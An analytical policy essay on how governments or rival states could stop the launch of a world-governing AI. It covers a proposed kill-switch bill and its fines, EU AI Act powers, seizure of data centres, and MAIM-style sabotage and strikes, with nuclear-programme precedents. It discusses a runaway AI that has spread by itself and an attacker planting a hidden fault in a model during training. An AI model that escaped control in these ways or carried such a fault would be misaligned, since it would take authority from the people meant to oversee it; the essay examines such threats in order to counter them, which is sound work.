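The ban would cover development, so it would apply to a system still inside the company, even before its weights exist. The bill would also pause other advanced AI work until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September, and MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. The first part of the definition is so broad that people could argue about whether models already on sale meet it. The ban also differs from a veto because nobody could approve a good AI without a new law. It would bind only builders within reach of American courts, which is why the sponsors also want the government to seek international agreements.

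California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of how they have assessed the risk of catastrophe from using their models internally. This informs officials but doesn't let them forbid anything. If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, so California would probably have to create any stronger power before then.

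### What $20 million a day buys

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could owe up to $20 million for each day it broke an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both figures are revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year, and OpenAI's is uncertain.

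1. $65 billion over 365 days is about $178 million a day, and $70 billion is about $192 million.
2. The maximum fine of $20 million is 11% of the first figure and 10% of the second.
3. To cost a full day's revenue, the fine would have to be nine or ten times larger.

Suppose officials order a company to shut down a product that brings in $50 million a day. If the company defies the order, it keeps the $50 million and owes a $20 million fine. The gain from defiance is somewhat smaller than $30 million because a shutdown would save some running costs, and the company would also worry about its contracts, its reputation and what the government might do next. The fine also comes only after a hearing. A veto holder would probably get more use from the bill's clause that lets the Attorney General go to court when a violation "is about to occur", because the court could issue an injunction before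 the violation happens.

The fine would do little to deter the builder of a world-governing AI. Suppose the builder values a successful launch at $1 trillion, loses nothing by obeying, and expects to defy the order for 90 days before being stopped. The fine would total $1.8 billion. Without a fine, interception would have to be certain to deter the builder. With it, the required chance of interception is 1,000/1,001.8, or 99.8%. A fine ten times larger would lower the required chance to 98.2%. Legislators would deter such a builder more effectively by raising the chance of interception, or by setting criminal penalties for the people whose help it needs.

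### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and test the models itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $1.95 billion, which the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fines would take 97 days to reach.

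Most of these powers apply to the market, so if a company has never offered its model in Europe, there is nothing to withdraw. The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as no product depends on it and nobody's rights are affected. Under the preamble, however, models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A world-governing AI would certainly be in that group. But the preamble also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, and a builder could describe its AI that way until the day it launched.

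The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds a similar gap in the duty to report serious incidents. The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report these incidents, but it defines a serious incident only for systems, which are models set up for some use.

The Commission has leverage over a company that sells other models in Europe, because the fine is a share of the company's worldwide revenue. That might be enough to make an ordinary business hand over documents about a private model, but the Commission can't send anyone to switch off a data centre in Texas.

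### Objections to giving governments this power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would turn off, or when. Parts of the AI Kill Switch Act are open to this objection. The Act calls for action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, and its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe almost any software bug.

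The bill's clear triggers are the numerical ones, ten deaths or $100 million, and they are met only after the harm is done. Officials allowed to act on a prediction need discretion, and a company can always claim that they used it unfairly. A licence avoids much of this difficulty. If no one may use a certain kind of system without approval, officials only have to show that the company lacked approval, not that a catastrophe was coming. They still need a clear rule about which systems require approval, and a threshold for training computation would be easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence.

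The fear of political abuse is harder to answer. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly deciding that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee isn't, so that one party gets the best AI before an election. Or the president might hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. When the government stopped Anthropic in June, the two had been in a legal fight since February, after the Defense Department tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the order, but the order's secrecy makes it impossible to rule out.

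The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic, which has drafted its own bill, took a similar position on the night it shut down Fable 5, saying the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

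Those safeguards mostly apply after the order, so they needn't delay it. A court can review a shutdown the following week while the system stays off. But the safeguards can't make officials refuse a launch they want to approve. A government that expected to control the AI might approve a launch that most of the world would refuse, and courts probably wouldn't stop it. Sharing the decision among several governments would help, as would sharing the keys to a chip.

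Some opponents of licensing rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. AI models produce language, and American courts have treated computer code as speech. If a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it is a form of censorship in advance, which courts dislike more than punishment afterwards. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who expects the courts to settle the disputes that began in June and gives this as one reason he prefers to regulate the companies.

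Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the full case for that approach, arguing that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations rather than to particular models or uses. This also suits a launch veto, since a rule about how a company runs its business applies to everything it does in private. A company couldn't escape the rule by refusing to release anything. But the law would cover only developers above a certain size, so it wouldn't reach a small group with a stolen copy of the weights.

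A launch veto is also less of a threat to speech than a release licence. It forbids people to run a system that takes authority over others, which is closer to operating a reactor than to publishing a book. The Supreme Court has also allowed some censorship in advance under strict conditions. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film licensing, it required the censor to bear the burden of proof and to get the matter before a court quickly. The FRONTIER Act would probably do fairly well on that test, because the Secretary has to justify the order at a prompt hearing.

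In March 1979 a US federal judge forbade the magazine *The Progressive* to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, on grounds of catastrophic danger. Its editors thought the order was wrong but obeyed it for six months, until a newspaper in the same city printed much of the information from another source and the government dropped the case.

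## Seizure, sabotage and military strikes

If the builder of a world-governing AI disobeys a judge, somebody has to stop the machines, and how hard that is depends mostly on where they are. A state can send police into a building on its own soil and send them back the next day. If the machines belong to another state, or to a company that another state protects, no court can enforce the veto, and the remaining options are pressure, sabotage and bombing.

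### A company on the state's own soil

If officials learn that a company in their country is about to launch a forbidden AI, police would have to cut the data centre's network first, ideally before anyone inside knew they were coming. Otherwise the company could send a copy of the weights abroad in minutes. Cutting the electricity from outside may fail, because large data centres have backup generators and some have their own gas turbines. Police would have to go in, switch the machines off and stay. If the AI could also run at two of the company's other sites, police would have to raid all three at once.

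The US government has seized companies in the past. In April 1944 the retailer Montgomery Ward defied a wartime labour ruling, so President Roosevelt sent the army to its Chicago headquarters, and two soldiers carried the chairman out of the building. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The steel companies sued, and 55 days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize the mills. If a court returned a data centre to an AI company in the same way, the company could then launch its AI, so officials would want a statute behind them, such as the bill on emergency orders now before Congress.

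A raid has an important advantage over a bombing because officials keep control afterwards. They can question the engineers, search other buildings and make cloud companies report suspicious customers. Anyone hiding with a copy of the weights would need chips, power and time while the police searched for them.

Political support for a raid may be harder to find later. Barnett expects that as businesses, armed forces and ordinary people come to depend on AI, switching it off will become more harmful and less popular. AI companies will also grow richer and more influential, and may use their own systems to persuade the public. A builder could exploit this dependence by running the forbidden model in the same building as services that hospitals use.

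The government could take over the project instead of stopping it, but it would then have the weights, the machines and probably the staff. Even if it seized the AI to prevent a launch, it could launch the AI itself a month later, and the veto holder would have no more power over the government than over the company. The veto holder should therefore want it arranged before the raid that the seized weights and machines will go to several independent guards, with the keys split among them.

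### The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction

Other states may be the only ones able to stop a government that builds a world-governing AI itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that other states would try to stop it. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could still destroy the other in return.

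Applied to a launch, MAIM gives each great power a veto over its rivals' attempts to dominate the world with AI, which it enforces itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can see a dangerous project while there is still time to stop it.
2. They can disable it, by sabotage or by military strikes.
3. They will be willing to do so, because the alternative is domination by the builder or by an AI that nobody controls.
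4. The builder knows all this and holds back.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main critics of MAIM. They say the comparison with nuclear deterrence was only meant to help readers understand the idea. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM acts before the builder succeeds, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it doesn't matter much whether the builder can identify the saboteur, since the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement, lasting some years, until states can verify each other's conduct.

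Their proposals are meant to make this less dangerous. States would discuss which activities they would attack, try mild sabotage before anything worse, and allow inspections. They would avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals took it as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposed building data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### Can rivals see the danger in time?

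Hendrycks and his co-authors name one activity that would justify an attack, an "intelligence recursion" in which many AIs do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A state that reached this point might leap far ahead of its rivals or lose control of its AIs.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher also work, argues that this red line is hard to monitor. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work grows gradually, so a builder can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it, while foreign spies know less than the developers. Waiting to attack until AI systems are already working as researchers also leaves very little room for error.

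Spies may also watch the wrong things. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that they can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors. A state could therefore miss a real threat, or mistake a new cloud service for one and attack it. Because missing a real threat is worse, a nervous state has a reason to attack on weak evidence. Each side knows this about the other, so each has a reason to strike first.

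Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line needn't be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the line clear, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far.

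This is a good reply to the charge that a vague threat can't deter anyone, but it doesn't help a state that has failed to notice the danger. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a state can't see whether its rival has crossed the line that triggers sabotage. The state could instead threaten ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI knows of no precedent for that kind of blackmail.

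A launch is probably even harder to detect than a recursion. A data centre running a world-governing AI may look the same from a satellite and use as much electricity as one that answers customers' questions. If rivals wait for the launch itself, only a spy or a defector is likely to warn them.

### What an attack can destroy

The case for the second premise is that frontier AI depends on things that are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that builders can't easily hide them underground. Most AI companies have poor security. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the builder needs for research.

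MIRI replies that an attack would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier copy. A computer worm that destroys hardware would have to spread through different kinds of machines run by different organisations, whose staff could turn off the power before it got far. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue more slowly, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

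The delay depends heavily on when the attack comes. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and an attack destroys most of them but leaves the builder with 20,000 chips elsewhere and a recent copy of the weights.

| Day of the attack | Training still to do on 100,000 chips | Time it takes on 20,000 chips | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 days | 450 days | 360 days |
| 50 | 50 days | 250 days | 200 days |
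| 90 | 10 days | 50 days | 40 days |
| After 100 | None | None | None |

A missile strike after training ends can destroy the machines, but a copy of the weights can survive elsewhere and run on a small cluster. The strike may still delay a launch that needs many running copies, until the builder rents or buys more chips.

One kind of sabotage would also affect copies of the weights. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that an attacker could plant a hidden fault in a model during training, or merely claim to have done so. The builder might then be afraid to let the AI govern the world. The threat fails if the builder can find an older copy that it trusts, or if it is reckless enough to launch anyway, which could be disastrous if the AI is faulty.

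*Against Racing to AGI* warns that if rivals improve their defences against hackers and saboteurs, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Even missile attacks might not be enough once the AI has been launched. Barnett describes a RAND study of extreme measures against an AI that has spread by itself, such as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to burn out electronics on the ground, but some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

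### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

States have attacked other states' nuclear programmes several times, so there is some evidence about how long the effects last. Enrichment, which appears in the table, means concentrating the form of uranium that bombs need, usually in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges.

| Target | Attack | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
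| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli air raid, 7 June 1981 | Disputed | Began a larger, secret enrichment effort |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli air raid, 6 September 2007 | Apparently permanent | Cleared the site and is not known to have rebuilt |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 | Between very little and two years | Replaced the broken centrifuges |
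| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | Between a few months and two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq never replaced it. But Saddam Hussein then put far more people and money into a secret enrichment programme that didn't need the reactor. One former Iraqi scientist said the staff had grown from about 400 to 7,000. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer, partly because it is unclear how serious Iraq was about building one before the raid. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors began to dismantle the programme.

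The raid on Syria worked best. Syria had one reactor, which it had built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Israel didn't admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. The civil war that began in 2011 also made Syria less likely to build another reactor, so the bombing may not be the only reason it didn't.

Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges by making them spin at the wrong speeds while operators saw normal readings. MIRI estimates that this was only 11% of the machines Stuxnet could have affected. American officials reportedly thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, but some outside experts doubted that it made much difference, since Iran soon had more centrifuges running than before.

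In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading scientists, and on 22 June American aircraft dropped very heavy bombs on the underground plant at Fordow. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later said up to two years. The strikes damaged buildings and machines, but Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July, and the agency could no longer verify where Iran kept about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

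These are only four cases, but attacks seem to cause the longest delays when a programme depends on one building and foreign help, and shorter ones when the target has its own experts and can move its essential equipment and materials. A builder with a finished AI is much more like Iran than Syria, because its engineers know how they made the model and weights are easier to hide than uranium. The chips are more like the Syrian reactor, because so few factories can replace them. Attacks on the chips or their supply could cause a long delay if they came before training had finished.

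### Would rivals attack, and would the builder back down?

Critics doubt that states would take such risks. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether any state could get a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. If a lead is unlikely to last, the rival has less reason to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They add that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuading because they already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

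Delaney estimates probabilities for the case where the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack hard enough to delay the American project by at least six months. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that a threat can look weak even to somebody who takes it seriously. The first two imply a 42% chance of a damaging attack, while the earlier calculation suggested that a builder with a large prize and a small penalty might need to expect a chance of 83% or more to be deterred.

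*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, the penalty S in the deterrence condition is close to zero, and only the certainty of interception would deter even a builder that fears no rival, as with the builder who would happily go to prison for its AI.

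MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, meaning attacks on things other than the AI project. That would raise S, but it would also bring the two states much closer to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a builder that won't give up, because the builder has to spend money on defences, which slows it down. They also argue that threats aimed at the riskiest methods may push the builder towards safer ones, and that if it refuses to negotiate, other states learn how hostile it is and can justify stronger measures. Even if this is all true, a slower builder with a well-defended project can still launch.

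Tan explains why nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of the attempt, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth 1,020 when the chance of disarming the enemy is 50%, and 9,100 when it is 10%. Well-protected missiles therefore make a first strike pointless. In Tan's AI race, the winner dominates its rival in every field, so the rival can't retaliate.

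Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that MAIM never relied on retaliation, because it works by stopping the builder beforehand. That makes the first two premises even more important, because rivals who don't see the project in time, or who only slow it down, won't get a second chance.

### A threat can bring the launch forward

Suppose a builder wants six more months of testing, which would raise the chance that its AI works as intended from 70% to 90%. It also expects a 10% chance each month that a rival will destroy the project. It then has a 53% chance of getting through the six months, so its overall chance of a successful launch is 48%, compared with 70% if it launches today. It would finish the tests only if the monthly risk of attack were below about 4%.

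The threat makes this builder launch an AI that is more likely to go wrong. The builder would wait if it believed it would be safe as long as it didn't launch. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that deterrence needs both a promise to hurt an opponent that defects and a promise to leave alone one that cooperates. Others have little reason to believe the second promise when it comes from a state that is itself ahead in AI.

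The paper's most unusual suggestion is that such a state install a mechanism that damages its own assets if it breaks its word. A switch might automatically cut the power to its important military data centres if credible evidence showed that it had struck first. Because the state could build new AI systems without the switch, the paper suggests that discovering such a system should also trigger the damage. The paper calls the idea speculative, and rivals would have to trust whoever judged the evidence. For a launch veto, a similar switch could cut the power to a country's largest data centres if that country launched a forbidden AI, though the AI might be running elsewhere by then.

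Two proposals from researchers at RAND rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets ahead. Neither proposal would stop a forbidden launch, but both could make a veto easier to obey, because a state that expects to survive a rival's progress loses less by waiting. This reasoning probably holds for ordinary military AI, but it is weaker for an AI that could take lasting authority over everyone.

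### Punishment without a Security Council veto

States could agree in advance to act together rather than alone. The United Nations Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China, the two states most likely to build a world-governing AI, can each block its decisions. A launch veto that relied on the Council would therefore fail against either of them.

The United States tried to solve the equivalent problem for nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mines. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the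 existing ones destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishment. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids the Council by putting the two leading AI powers in charge. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. Enforcement would get tougher in stages:

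1. Members deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that stay outside, and work to stop smuggling.
2. If that fails, or if somebody is found working towards superintelligence, members use diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans.
3. Depending on how serious the project is, they can turn to other means of disrupting, slowing or impeding it.

The draft compares the last step with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. Yudkowsky, who had once imagined the Last Judge, wrote more bluntly in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", according to MIRI.

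Under the first article, every member must help with reasonable measures against projects in non-member states, or at least not obstruct them. The draft relies on this duty instead of a Security Council vote, because neither of the two great powers could then shield a third country's project without breaking the agreement. Members would also have to use a dispute-resolution process, to reduce unnecessary "Protective Actions". Scher and colleagues take this harsh approach because they think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, didn't stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons.

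Sanctions and a chip embargo would probably work against a third country that is still years from success. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up, which would leave time for both measures. They would do much less against a country that already had the AI's weights, because sanctions take months and an embargo doesn't affect chips the country already owns.

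The United States and China would have no authority above them, so if one of them decided to launch, only the other could enforce the veto. This is the same situation as under MAIM, except that inspectors might have given an earlier warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secret state-backed projects inside member countries are one of the main ways the agreement could fail.

The enforcer may also be building its own AI. AI Frontiers notes that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get there first. A state that bombs its rival's project and continues its own removes the competitor best able to stop it. Delaney expects that this would probably provoke escalation, but that a state frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own work. Such limits would make the threat more believable and the attack easier to justify. They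 would also have to start early. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan that let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place.
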